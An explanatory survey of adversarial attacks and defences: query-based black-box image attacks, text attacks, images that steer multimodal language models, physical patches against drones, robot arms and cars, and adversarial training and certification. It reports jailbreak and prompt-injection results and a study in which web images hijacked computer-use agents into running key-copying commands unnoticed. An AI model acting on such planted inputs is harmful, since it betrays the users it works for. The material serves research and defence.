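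The number of queries needed grows with the size of the image. Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, takes 268,203 input values, so estimating one full gradient takes 536,406 queries, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. *ZOO* needs fewer queries because it updates only 128 randomly chosen values at a time and searches for a coarse 32 × 32 perturbation, which it then enlarges to fit the image. With these shortcuts, the untargeted attack fooled Inception-v3 on 88.9% of images. It could run for up to 1,500 rounds, or 384,000 queries, per image, and its average L2 change was about three times that of Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack.

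### Random search

An attacker can also try random changes without estimating the gradient, keeping those that move the score the right way. For the linear classifier, they first move every pixel up or down by 0.03 at random, which gets about half the signs right. They then try reversing the change to one pixel at a time. Reversing a wrong sign lowers the score by 0.006, so 334 successful reversals are enough to change the classification of the image that scored +2. About half the attempts succeed, so this takes about 670 queries, a third of the number needed to estimate one gradient by finite differences.

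*Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) adapted this idea to image networks. Its L∞ attack first adds one-pixel-wide vertical stripes that use the full budget. In each round, it picks a square at a random position, sets every pixel in the square to the upper or lower limit of the budget (with the same sign throughout each colour channel), and queries the model. It keeps the change only if the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score narrows. The squares shrink on a fixed schedule as the attack proceeds.

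Squares work well against networks whose first layer scans the image with small square filters, because a solid block of changed pixels completely covers more filter positions than scattered pixels do. On ResNet-50, with a budget of 0.05, the attack succeeded on every image and needed 73 queries on average. Changing the same number of pixels at scattered positions raised the average to 339. VGG-16 took 31 queries on average, and the stripes alone fooled it on at least half of the images.

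The Square Attack also works on models with gradient masking, whose slopes are close to zero or misleading even though harmful inputs lie nearby. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L∞ attacks, but they limited the size of the changes in the L2 norm instead. With a limit of 2.5, PGD left a robust accuracy of 36.0% even after 100 random restarts, while a single run of the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. A black-box attack can therefore be a useful test even for developers who have the parameters. The Square Attack is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, which *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes as the basis of the RobustBench leaderboard for defended models.

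### Following the boundary with labels alone

If the service returns only the most likely label, small changes to an input usually have no visible effect. Near the decision boundary, however, a tiny change can flip the label, so attackers who see only labels work with inputs close to it.

This is easy for the linear classifier. The attacker takes any image labelled negative and blends it with the positive one, halving the interval about ten times until the blend is almost exactly on the boundary. They then raise each pixel of the blend in turn by 0.03 and use the resulting label to work out the sign of that pixel's weight. Finding every sign takes about 1,010 queries, and the signs are all the fast gradient sign method needs. A neural network's boundary is curved, so signs measured at one point may be wrong elsewhere and the attacker has to keep measuring.

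*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduced the Boundary Attack, the first attack of this kind to work on ImageNet networks. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as random noise, and moves towards the original image. Each round takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original constant, then a small step towards the original. The attack keeps the new image if the model still misclassifies it, and otherwise returns to the previous one. It also adjusts the length of the sideways steps so that about half of them succeed, a sign that the boundary between right and wrong answers is roughly flat at that scale.

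The attack's final changes were about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, but on ResNet-50 it needed about 1.2 million queries to converge. Carlini and Wagner's attack used 16,000 predictions and 16,000 gradients. An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop much earlier. In one targeted example, the image clearly looked like a cat to a person after about 10,000 queries, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

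Gradient masking doesn't stop this attack either. Multiplying the linear classifier's parameters by 100 hides its gradients but doesn't move its boundary, so an attacker who uses only the labels finds the same harmful change. Brendel and colleagues confirmed this on networks with defensive distillation. Compared with undistilled networks, the attack's typical squared change rose by about a sixth on MNIST and slightly more than doubled on CIFAR-10, where it remained tiny. They also fooled Clarifai's brand and celebrity recognition models using only the top name returned. Most of those attacks needed larger changes than the attacks on ImageNet networks, and some left slightly visible noise.

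The Boundary Attack learns little from its failed steps. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, use failures and successes alike to estimate the direction of the gradient:

1. Blend the current misclassified image with the original until it lies just on the wrong side of the boundary.
2. Add B small random changes u₁, …, u_B to that image, one per query. Record φ = +1 when the answer is wrong and −1 when it is right, then average the products: g ≈ (1/B) Σ φ_b·u_b.
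3. Move along g, halving the step until the answer is wrong, and return to the first step.

Each label gives one bit, but the errors average out over many labels. For the linear classifier, 100 labels produce a direction whose cosine with the true gradient is about 0.24, and 1,000 labels raise it to about 0.62. An attacker who moved from the original image along the 1,000-label direction would cross the boundary after about 1.6 times the smallest possible L2 change.

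With 1,000 queries per image on CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump kept every pixel within 8/255 of its original value for about 70% of images. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do as well. Targeted attacks still needed many queries, and on ImageNet 25,000 queries were not enough to match the white-box methods.

Later attacks save queries by simplifying the search. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tests three of them. RayS searches for the nearest boundary among a discrete set of directions, and SurFree treats the boundary as flat and uses geometry to find it. The third, from *ADBA* (2024), compares two directions at the same distance. If only one produces a wrong answer, that direction is better, so the attack doesn't need to measure exactly where the boundary lies in each.

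Attacks still need far more queries when a model returns only labels than when it returns scores. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that strong attacks need dozens of queries with scores and thousands with labels alone. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) reports up to tens of thousands with labels alone.

### Restricting answers and detecting attacks

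A service that hides its scores can therefore force query attackers to send perhaps a hundred times as many queries. Hiding scores gives little protection to a model with a nearly flat boundary, such as the linear classifier, and none against transfer attacks, which don't use the target's scores. It also deprives honest customers of information they may need, such as how confident the model is in a diagnosis.

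Some defences keep the scores but make them less useful to an attacker. *Random Logit Scaling* proposes multiplying the logits by a random factor. A score of 2 might come back as 1.7 on one query and 2.4 on the next, a variation far larger than the difference of 0.00002 that a finite-difference attack tries to measure. But a positive scaling factor never changes which class scores highest, so the scaling doesn't affect an attacker who uses only labels. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) also tries to mislead attackers who use scores. Attackers can respond to such defences by averaging repeated queries or making larger changes to the input, and *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) is designed for attackers who adapt in such ways.

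Rate limits must be strict to slow attackers much. Chen and colleagues noted in 2019 that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, 1.2 million queries take about 11 hours, 20,000 take 11 minutes and 1,000 take 33 seconds. The average Square Attack on ResNet-50 would finish in under three seconds. A limit strict enough to stop it would also block many ordinary customers, and an attacker can open several accounts to get around the limit. Charging for each query similarly discourages attacks that need many queries more than those that need few.

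Operators can also look for query attacks with a stateful detector, which stores recent inputs and raises an alarm when too many new ones closely resemble them. Finite differences are very easy to detect this way, because each of the 2,000 queries on the linear classifier differs from the original in only one pixel. In the L∞ Square Attack, no two queries differ by more than twice the budget at any pixel. Attackers can spread their queries over several accounts or disguise each one, for example by shifting the image or changing its brightness. The detector therefore needs a similarity measure that still matches images after such edits, but if the measure is too broad, it will flag customers who upload consecutive video frames.

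*From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 120 studies of language-model services, found that researchers had tested defences on production services less than half as often as attacks, so there is less evidence on how well defences work in real services.

A stateful detector also cannot detect a pure transfer attack, which may send only one altered image. Attackers can combine the two approaches. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier variant of the Boundary Attack that uses a substitute model's gradient to choose more promising steps, so it needs far fewer queries if the substitute resembles the target.

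## Adversarial text, images shown to language models, and physical objects

Transfer attacks and query attacks on image files work by changing many pixel values slightly. Attackers have less freedom with text or physical objects. They can't change a word by 3% the way they can a pixel value, and someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can't control the rest of the scene or the camera angle.

### Changing words instead of pixels

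A language model reads text as discrete tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can't change the text by a small step along the gradient and has to replace, insert or delete whole tokens. Attacks are usually limited to a certain number of changed words or characters, and a reader must still understand the text in the same way.

The linear classifier can serve as a spam filter if each of its 1,000 inputs is 1 when a particular word appears in a message and 0 when it doesn't. Suppose a message scores +2, which counts as spam. An attacker using synonym substitution replaces words with others of similar meaning. Replacing a word of weight +0.1 with a synonym of weight −0.1 lowers the score by 0.2, so ten such replacements bring it down to 0 and the filter lets the message through.

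In character substitution, the attacker misspells a word, for example by swapping two letters or using a digit that resembles a letter. People still recognise the word, but the new spelling isn't in the filter's list. Each misspelling lowers the score by only 0.1, so the attacker needs twenty. Modern language models can represent any word because they split unfamiliar strings into smaller tokens, but a misspelling still replaces a familiar token with an unusual sequence of tokens.

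An attacker who sees only scores can delete each word in turn to find out which ones matter most, then try replacements for those. An attacker who has the parameters can use gradients after all. The model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the loss has a slope g with respect to those numbers. For a candidate replacement at one position:

change in loss ≈ (e_new − e_old) · g

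Here e_old and e_new are the embeddings of the current token and the candidate. With 20 positions and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are a million single-token replacements, and one gradient computation is enough to rank them all. The ranking is approximate because the distance between two embeddings isn't small. The attacker therefore runs the model on the most promising candidates, keeps the best one and repeats the search.

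Success rates for text attacks depend heavily on how strictly researchers check that the altered text keeps its original meaning. If swapping in a supposed synonym turns a good review into a lukewarm one, a classifier that changes its answer has not made a mistake. An unrestricted token search often produces strings that nobody would write, so they are easier to spot.

Adversarial text can also stop a language model from refusing requests, and Talluri cites tests in which it did so almost every time. In prompt injection, the attacker puts ordinary written instructions, which take no search to find, into a web page or document that the model will read while working for someone else. Talluri cites a 97-task test in which such instructions reduced the share of tasks completed by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, from 69% to 45%.

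### Images that steer a written answer

Many language models also accept images. An image encoder converts the picture into embeddings, which the model processes together with the embeddings of the user's words. Because pixel values can change in small steps, attackers can apply gradient methods to images more easily than to text.

The attacker doesn't have to specify the answer word by word. Let f be an image encoder and x_target a picture of whatever the model should describe. A simple version of the attack is:

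maximise cos( f(x + δ), f(x_target) ) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

If a photograph of a butterfly has nearly the same embedding as a photograph of a man asleep among cats, the model writes about the man and the cats. Every sentence of the answer depends on the same few embeddings, so a small change to the image can change the whole answer.

The encoders of commercial models are secret, so attackers compute the change on public encoders and rely on it transferring to the commercial ones. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used three versions of CLIP, a public model trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. They made the altered image match the target in several of the encoders' later layers, not only the last. They also cropped the image at random, switched off random parts of the encoders at each step, and penalised changes that suited one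 encoder much better than another.

They altered 1,000 photographs, each towards a randomly chosen target, and showed them to ten commercial models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1. With changes limited to 16 on the 0–255 scale, the attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, compared with 36.2% for an earlier attack that used the same three encoders. On six of the models, halving the limit to 8 reduced the average success rate from 81.4% to 47.7%. Altering each image took about four minutes on one consumer graphics card. In the 2016 experiments on image classifiers, targeted attacks computed on a single network transferred at most 4% of the time, even though they made larger changes.

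The comparison somewhat favours the new attack, because its definition of success is looser. A language model compared each description of an altered image with a description of the target, and any similarity score above 0.5 counted as a success. Some answers mixed elements of the original and the target. When the researchers altered a picture of a toy fire engine to resemble geese on water, several models described geese beside a colourful dock, and Gemini 3.1 called the picture a surreal composite.

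Two other tests did not depend on that similarity score. In the first, Nie and colleagues asked six models questions about the original images, and average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1% when the models saw the altered versions instead. In the second, they asked models to flag unsafe images, as a content moderator would. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the originals but only 9.1% of the altered versions, and Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. More reasoning did not reliably help, and with high reasoning effort the attack's success rate on GPT-5.5 rose from 64% to 70%, perhaps because the extra reasoning started from the same misleading embeddings.

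These attacks can also survive whatever processing chat services apply to uploaded pictures. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, used through their normal browser interfaces, describing an altered picture of a panda as a dog and an altered picture of a pizza as elephants. These are selected examples, so they don't indicate how often the attack works.

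### When the model controls a computer

A computer-use agent is a model that looks at screenshots and operates the mouse, keyboard and terminal. If an image on a web page changes what the model writes, the agent may act on the changed output. For the attack to succeed, the output must be in a form that the agent's software recognises as an action, and the action must work.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, measured how many attacks got past each stage. They optimised images of 700 × 500 pixels to make an agent enter a harmful terminal command, such as one to copy a private key, change a configuration file or stop a service. They placed the images on web pages they controlled and gave agents harmless tasks that involved visiting those pages. The agents ran on five small open models, and the researchers had full access to the target model when optimising each image.

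Across 600 cases, the model produced the attacker's text in 84.5%, the software accepted it as the intended action in 47.0%, and the computer actually changed as planned in 20.3%. The rate of successful changes ranged from 55.8% for one model to zero for another, even though the second model produced the attacker's text every time. In one successful case, the agent ran the harmful command and then resumed installing the program the user had asked for, so a user who checked only the finished task might not have noticed the attack.

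These conditions favoured the attacker, because the agents' legitimate tasks already required a terminal and the image always appeared where the attacker had planned. In a separate check, the image worked in 11 of 12 attempts at its original position and in none of 96 attempts across eight shifted positions. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) likewise found that earlier image attacks worked very poorly on pages whose content changes. Its own attack, designed for such pages, did better on every agent and website tested.

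### Patterns that work from many angles

Position matters even more for a physical object, which a camera records from changing distances and in changing light. If the linear classifier's picture shifts by one pixel and the weights' signs follow no regular pattern, only about half of the attacker's changes still have the right sign, and the attack has no more effect than random noise.

Attackers deal with this by optimising the change for many conditions at once, a method called expectation over transformation:

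maximise E_{t∼T} [ L(θ, t(x + δ), y) ] over all δ within the budget

T is a range of random transformations, such as rotation, scaling and changes of brightness. Each t is one drawn from that range, and E is the average over such draws. At every step the attacker draws a few transformations, averages their gradients and updates δ. In *FlyTrap*, for example, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) varied noise, brightness, contrast, saturation and hue when designing a pattern to print on an umbrella.

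Making a change robust reduces its effect at a given size. Suppose the linear classifier's image can land in any of four alignments. The attacker must set each pixel according to the average of four weights, many of which cancel. At 0.03 per pixel, the best pattern lowers the score by about 1.1 in each alignment instead of 3, and flipping a score of +2 takes a change of about 0.053 per pixel instead of 0.02. Attacks on image networks weaken less, because these networks respond to the same shapes in different places, but physical attacks still generally need larger changes than digital ones.

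Many physical attackers therefore stop trying to be invisible and use an adversarial patch, a small area in which they can choose any colours. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025) formulates the search for one as:

maximise E_{x, t} [ J( P(x, p, t) ) ] over all patches p within an area limit

P pastes the patch p into the scene x at a random placement t, and J measures the harm, such as how far a robot's movements deviate. Because the average covers scenes as well as placements, a single printed patch can work in scenes the attacker has never photographed. For wearable patterns, such as shirts designed to make a person detector miss the wearer, the attacker must also include folds and stretching among the transformations.

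Road signs were an early target. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) lists more than a dozen attacks on sign recognition, some of which use lasers, shadows or stickers on the camera instead of changing the sign. Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), one of the best known, made a recognition model read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign.

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) tested altered speed-limit signs on a car with a commercial recognition system. The researchers computed the alterations with random variations in viewing conditions, printed the signs at full size, and drove the car past them. They had no access to the system's model, but the signs fooled it consistently in real driving conditions. The researchers describe this as the first successful physical attack on a commercial classification system.

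### Drones and robot arms

Xie and colleagues used their umbrella against drones that follow a person. Such a drone draws a box around the person in each video frame and adjusts its distance to keep the box the same size. The printed pattern makes the box shrink to a small part of the umbrella. The software interprets the smaller box as the person moving away, so the drone flies closer.

The researchers tested three consumer drones whose software they could not inspect, flying each one ten times. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away. It came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in 60% of flights and within 6 metres in 30%, but never crashed. Two lighter drones, which follow at about 2 metres, crashed in 60% and 80% of flights. The paper's 100% figure comes from tests in which the researchers knew the tracking model and a person carried the drone forward by hand.

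Only one of the umbrella designs worked on the commercial drones, and its pattern resembled a standing person. On recorded video, patterns computed by the same method had scored an average of 33.9% across several tracking models, slightly less than the 36.0% for an ordinary printed photograph of the person being followed. The flights show that the drones have a dangerous weakness, but an attacker may not need an adversarial pattern to exploit it.

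A vision-language-action model controls a robot by turning a camera image and a written instruction into movements. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) put a printed patch 18 cm square in the workspace of a real arm controlled by the open model OpenVLA-7B. In 50 trials per condition, the arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% at moving a toy tiger between two bowls. The attacker needed information from inside the model but had only the opening frames of a task from which to design the patch. In simulation, blurring or compressing the camera image reduced the average failure rate by less than two percentage points.

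The real-arm trials compared the patch with an empty workspace, so part of the drop could come from adding any unfamiliar object. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) also tested an ordinary patch in its benchmark. The robot failed 23.5% of the time with no patch, 39.5% with an ordinary patch and 100% with an adversarial one computed with full access to the model. If a real arm reacts similarly to an ordinary patch, the unfamiliar object would explain only a small part of the 60- and 50-point drops.

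### From a fooled component to a fooled system

Robot arms of this kind act almost directly on the model's output. A car has more software between the camera and the wheels, and attacks on cars lose much more of their effect. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested three published attacks on four production cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. The attacks, including RP2, use stickers to hide a stop sign or a speed-limit sign from the car.

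In 28 of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and substitute model, the car recognised the sign in all three runs. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, the attack succeeded in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between research models. The researchers drove at 5 mph in a rooftop car park on sunny afternoons, so the results are weak evidence about faster driving or bad light.

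They suggest that one cause is memory. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after detecting it for one second, and cleared it only after driving past its position. A hiding attack must therefore work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. An attack with a 90% chance of success at each of ten independent moments has only a 35% chance of hiding the sign throughout. When the researchers accounted for this memory, the success rates of some attacks fell from a reported 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the recognition model.

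Memory can't explain all the failed attacks, though. The one car without memory recognised the stop sign in every attack, and the car that was fooled had memory. The attacks probably also transferred poorly to the cars' unknown models. Memory helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there. A fake sign that works 10% of the time at each of ten moments has a 65% chance of working at least once, after which the car remembers it.

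The later stages of driving software can also compensate for errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites work in which attacks made a detector miss objects more than 70% of the time but had no effect on a complete system with tracking, planning and control. It also cites a patch on the road surface that made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. Tracking helps most when the attack occasionally fails, because the system can carry a correct detection into the next frame. The system has no correct frames to use if a patch pushes steering in the same direction in every frame.

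Extra sensors help if the attack doesn't affect them. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026), an adversarial object reduced a robot's success by 14% to 19% when one camera could see it and by 31% to 40% when three could. Extra cameras are therefore a weak safeguard if they can all see the object. A different kind of sensor should be harder to fool with a printed pattern, such as a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. However, Xie and colleagues cite work on physical objects designed to be invisible to both a camera and a lidar.

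Safe fallback behaviour may explain some of the differences between the drones. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two that crashed lack the larger drone's checks on the state of the tracker. But stopping safely doesn't protect against an attacker who wants the machine to stop, or one who delays its response with [an object built to slow the system down](#). In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a real robot arm stayed still whenever a printed patch was in view and resumed its task when the researchers removed the patch.

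The published attacks on road signs were designed to fool a recognition model, so their failure on production cars is weaker evidence about an attacker who plans for the whole system. Xie and colleagues tested such an attack against PercepGuard, a defence that checks whether a tracked box moves the way a pedestrian's would. On recorded video, PercepGuard detected 60.7% of their original attacks, but only 2.8% after they redesigned the pattern to make the box move plausibly.

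## Defences against adversarial inputs and how they are tested

The most widely used defence against adversarial inputs is to train the model on them. Other defences prove that small changes to an input can't alter the model's answer, or clean and screen inputs before the model receives them. A defence is hard to judge because a badly chosen attack can fail even when the model isn't robust.

### Adversarial training

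Ordinary training looks for parameters that give a low loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for parameters that still give a low loss after an attacker has made the worst change the budget allows to every image. Mądry and colleagues wrote this as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

E is the average over the training examples. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is ordinary training. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD):

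1. Take a batch of training images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Hold the parameters fixed and run several PGD steps, often ten, to raise the loss.
3. Update the parameters on the altered images, as in ordinary training.
4. Attack the updated model afresh with the next batch.

For the linear classifier, the inner problem has an exact solution. With a budget of 0.03 per pixel, the attacker can always move the score by 3 in the wrong direction, so adversarial training is ordinary training with 3 subtracted from every margin. This shift is proportional to the total size of the weights, so a weight is worth keeping only if its pixel's signal is larger than the attacker's change. Each pixel in the hypothetical images described earlier carried a signal of only 0.01, so adversarial training would set all 1,000 weights to zero.

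Suppose the images also had one sturdier input, which is 0.8 in 90% of positive images and 0.2 in the rest, with the reverse in negative images. A change of 0.03 is too small to move this input past the midpoint between the two values. The adversarially trained classifier would use this input alone and be right 90% of the time, whether or not it was attacked. The original classifier was right 99.9% of the time on clean images and almost never under attack. Robustness here lowers accuracy on clean images by about ten percentage points, and no training method could avoid that loss.

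Ten PGD steps take ten forward and backward passes through the network, and the parameter update takes one more, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. "Free" adversarial training reduces this by using each backward pass to update both the image and the parameters. "Fast" adversarial training reduces it by replacing PGD with a single gradient-sign step from a random starting point. RobustBench, the public leaderboard of defended models, lists the fast method at 43.21% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a small network, and Mądry and colleagues' original model at 44.04% with a much larger one.

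Single-step training sometimes fails suddenly through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist the single-step attack used in training while its accuracy under PGD collapses, often to almost zero. The single-step method in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) failed in about half of its runs. With a safeguard added, it did not fail in any of four test runs and averaged 50.45% on CIFAR-10. The only method in the comparison that did better used several steps per image and required several times as much computation.

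TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, separates two sources of error. A model may misclassify the clean image, or it may classify the clean image correctly but so close to the decision boundary that a small change flips the answer. TRADES gives each its own term:

minimise over θ: E [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities for the altered image differ from those for the original. A larger β makes the model more stable but less accurate on unaltered images. On RobustBench, TRADES scores 53.08%, nine points more than Mądry and colleagues' model with the same architecture, but about two points less on clean images. Much of that gain may not come from the formula, because plain adversarial training scores 53.42% on a somewhat larger network if the developers stop before it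 overfits. Later variants give more weight to images the model gets wrong, or slightly disturb the parameters as well as the images during training.

Extra data has helped more than most changes to the loss function. One method from 2024 scores 57.09% on CIFAR-10 without extra data and 67.73% with 20 million synthetic images, although the second network is slightly smaller. The current leader used 300 million. Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, estimate that training at that scale takes more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, even though CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide.

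### How robust the best models are, and what they give up

The best robust accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list in April 2026 was 73.71%, with an L∞ perturbation budget of 8/255. An ordinarily trained network on the same list scored 0.0%.

Papers on defences usually report a robust model's accuracy on clean images, but seldom an ordinary model's accuracy for comparison. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) makes this comparison for 186 robust models from RobustBench. The table gives the best model's scores for each data set and the average loss of clean accuracy across all the robust models.

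| Data set and budget | Best robust accuracy | Same model on clean images | Average loss against the same architecture | Average loss against the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 7.9 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 4.0 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 14.0 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

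The loss against the same architecture is the better estimate of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy. These figures include only robust models whose exact architecture has a published score with ordinary training. Bunzel's wider comparison uses a related architecture when there is no such score, and it seems to compare some CIFAR-100 models with a score of 95.34% that belongs to CIFAR-10. That error would inflate its CIFAR-100 loss of 17.5 points.

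The last column is closer to what a buyer gives up, but it also reflects other differences between the models. The best ordinary ImageNet model, CoCa, was trained on billions of additional images, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no extra data. Robust models also improve with data on that scale. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) describes a large network, outside Bunzel's list, that beat the previous L∞ record on ImageNet by 11.4 points after training on a collection of more than a billion web images.

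Some developers reduce the loss of accuracy on clean images by combining two networks. MixedNUTS, which mixes the outputs of a robust and an ordinary classifier, reaches 95.19% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% under attack. Its clean accuracy is 4.3 points below that of the best ordinary model, about a third of the average loss.

### Guarantees and randomised smoothing

All these scores are upper limits, since a better attack might lower them. A certified defence gives a lower limit by proving that no change within some budget can alter the answer. For the image that the linear classifier scores +2, that budget is the 0.02 per pixel worked out earlier, since no smaller change can flip the decision.

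A program can start with the range of values each pixel may take and calculate the range each layer of a neural network can produce. These ranges usually grow too wide to prove anything unless developers train the network to keep them narrow. RobustBench lists one network trained this way, tested at CIFAR-10's usual L∞ budget. Its developers proved a robust accuracy of at least 32.24%, and attacks reduced its accuracy to 32.64%, so the true robust accuracy lies between these figures. But the network classifies only 44.73% of clean images correctly.

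Randomised smoothing, which Cohen and colleagues developed in 2019, works with networks of any design. It turns a classifier f into a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the class that f returns most often for x + η

Each value in η is noise drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose f outputs "cat" for a share p of the noisy copies of x, with p above one half. We want to know how far this share can fall when an attacker shifts x by δ.

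Only p is known about f, so the proof assumes the most damaging f consistent with p. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this f answers "cat" only at the points with the highest ratio of likelihood under noise around x to likelihood under noise around x + δ. With normal noise, this ratio depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ, so the worst "cat" region is everything on the near side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ.

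Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard normal number falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. To contain a share p of the noisy copies of x, the flat boundary must lie a distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. The attacker's shift brings the image closer to it by ‖δ‖₂, so the share of "cat" answers falls to:

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

"Cat" keeps its majority as long as this exceeds one half, which means as long as:

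‖δ‖₂ < R, where R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

For any other f, the share of "cat" answers falls by no more than this, so the radius R holds for every network.

With σ = 0.5, the noise shifts the linear classifier's score for the image that scores +2 by a random amount with standard deviation 0.5 × √(1,000 × 0.1²), or about 1.58. The score stays positive for Φ(2/1.58) = 89.7% of noisy copies. Since Φ⁻¹(0.897) is about 1.265, R is 0.5 × 1.265 = 0.63. This equals the smallest L2 change that flips this image, because the linear classifier's flat boundary is the worst case in the proof.

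For a real network, the operator has to estimate p by sampling. If 897 of 1,000 noisy copies are classified as positive, the operator can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least about 86%, which reduces R to about 0.55. More samples recover some of the lost radius, but even this guarantee takes 1,000 runs of the model per image. A larger σ increases R for a given p, but the extra noise makes the classifier less accurate.

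The guarantee covers only changes that are small in the L2 norm. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 values, and an L2 radius of 0.55 spread evenly over them allows each to change by about 0.0014. That is roughly a third of one step on the 0–255 scale, whereas RobustBench tests with changes of four steps. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel or adding a small patch can easily exceed the radius. The proof also shows only that the answer stays the same, so a wrong answer can be certified. Nor does the proof rule out errors in the program that carries out the mathematics. Talluri cites a test suite that revealed bugs in three established programs for verifying networks.

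### Cleaning and screening the input

Input purification tries to remove the perturbation before classification. Simple purifiers blur, compress or round the image. Suppose the linear classifier's operator rounds every pixel to the nearest 0.1, hoping to erase changes of 0.03. If the pixel values are evenly spread, rounding erases the change in about 70% of pixels. In the other 30%, the change pushes the pixel past a rounding threshold, and the rounded value moves by 0.1. The score still falls by about 300 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 3, as it did without the defence.

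DiffPure, a more sophisticated purifier, adds random noise to the image to mask the perturbation. It then reconstructs the picture with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise in many small steps. Habibi and colleagues list it at 71.29% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the usual L∞ budget, close to the best adversarially trained models. Later work by Kassis and colleagues, summarised by Talluri, found that earlier tests of diffusion purification had used faulty gradients through the long chain of denoising steps and had sampled too little of the randomness. When both flaws were corrected, its robustness collapsed, even when the defence took a majority vote over several purified copies.

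Unlike a stateful detector, an ordinary detector examines each input on its own and rejects those that look adversarial. An attacker who knows the detector can include it in the search:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) − λ · D(x + δ) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

D is the detector's suspicion score, and λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to evading detection. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors.

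Even without such attackers, most of a detector's alarms can be false when adversarial inputs are rare. If one image in 10,000 is adversarial and the detector catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of ordinary images, about 99% of its alarms are false.

### Why many defences failed

Rounding pixel values can make the linear classifier look robust without protecting it. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the slope of the loss through the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. PGD uses that slope to choose its changes, so it finds no adversarial input, and the tester reports that the defence works. This is called gradient masking, and it also made defensive distillation look strong.

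Athalye, Carlini and Wagner showed in 2018 how common this problem, which they called obfuscated gradients, was. They broke seven defences from a single leading conference, one of them only partly, and described how an attacker can get around each cause. If a step such as rounding has no useful slope, the attacker runs it normally but treats it as leaving the image unchanged when calculating gradients. For the linear classifier with rounding, this recovers the original attack. If the defence is random, the attacker averages gradients over many random draws, as designers of physical attacks do over camera angles. If a long chain of calculations makes the slopes vanish or explode, the attacker rewrites the problem in variables that avoid the chain.

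The study also listed checks for masking. PGD should beat a single gradient step, an attack with the parameters should beat one without them, and an attack with a large enough budget should always succeed. If any of these doesn't hold, the model's gradients are probably masked. Even adversarial training can mask gradients. Talluri cites work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES did so under some choices of batch size, learning rate and β.

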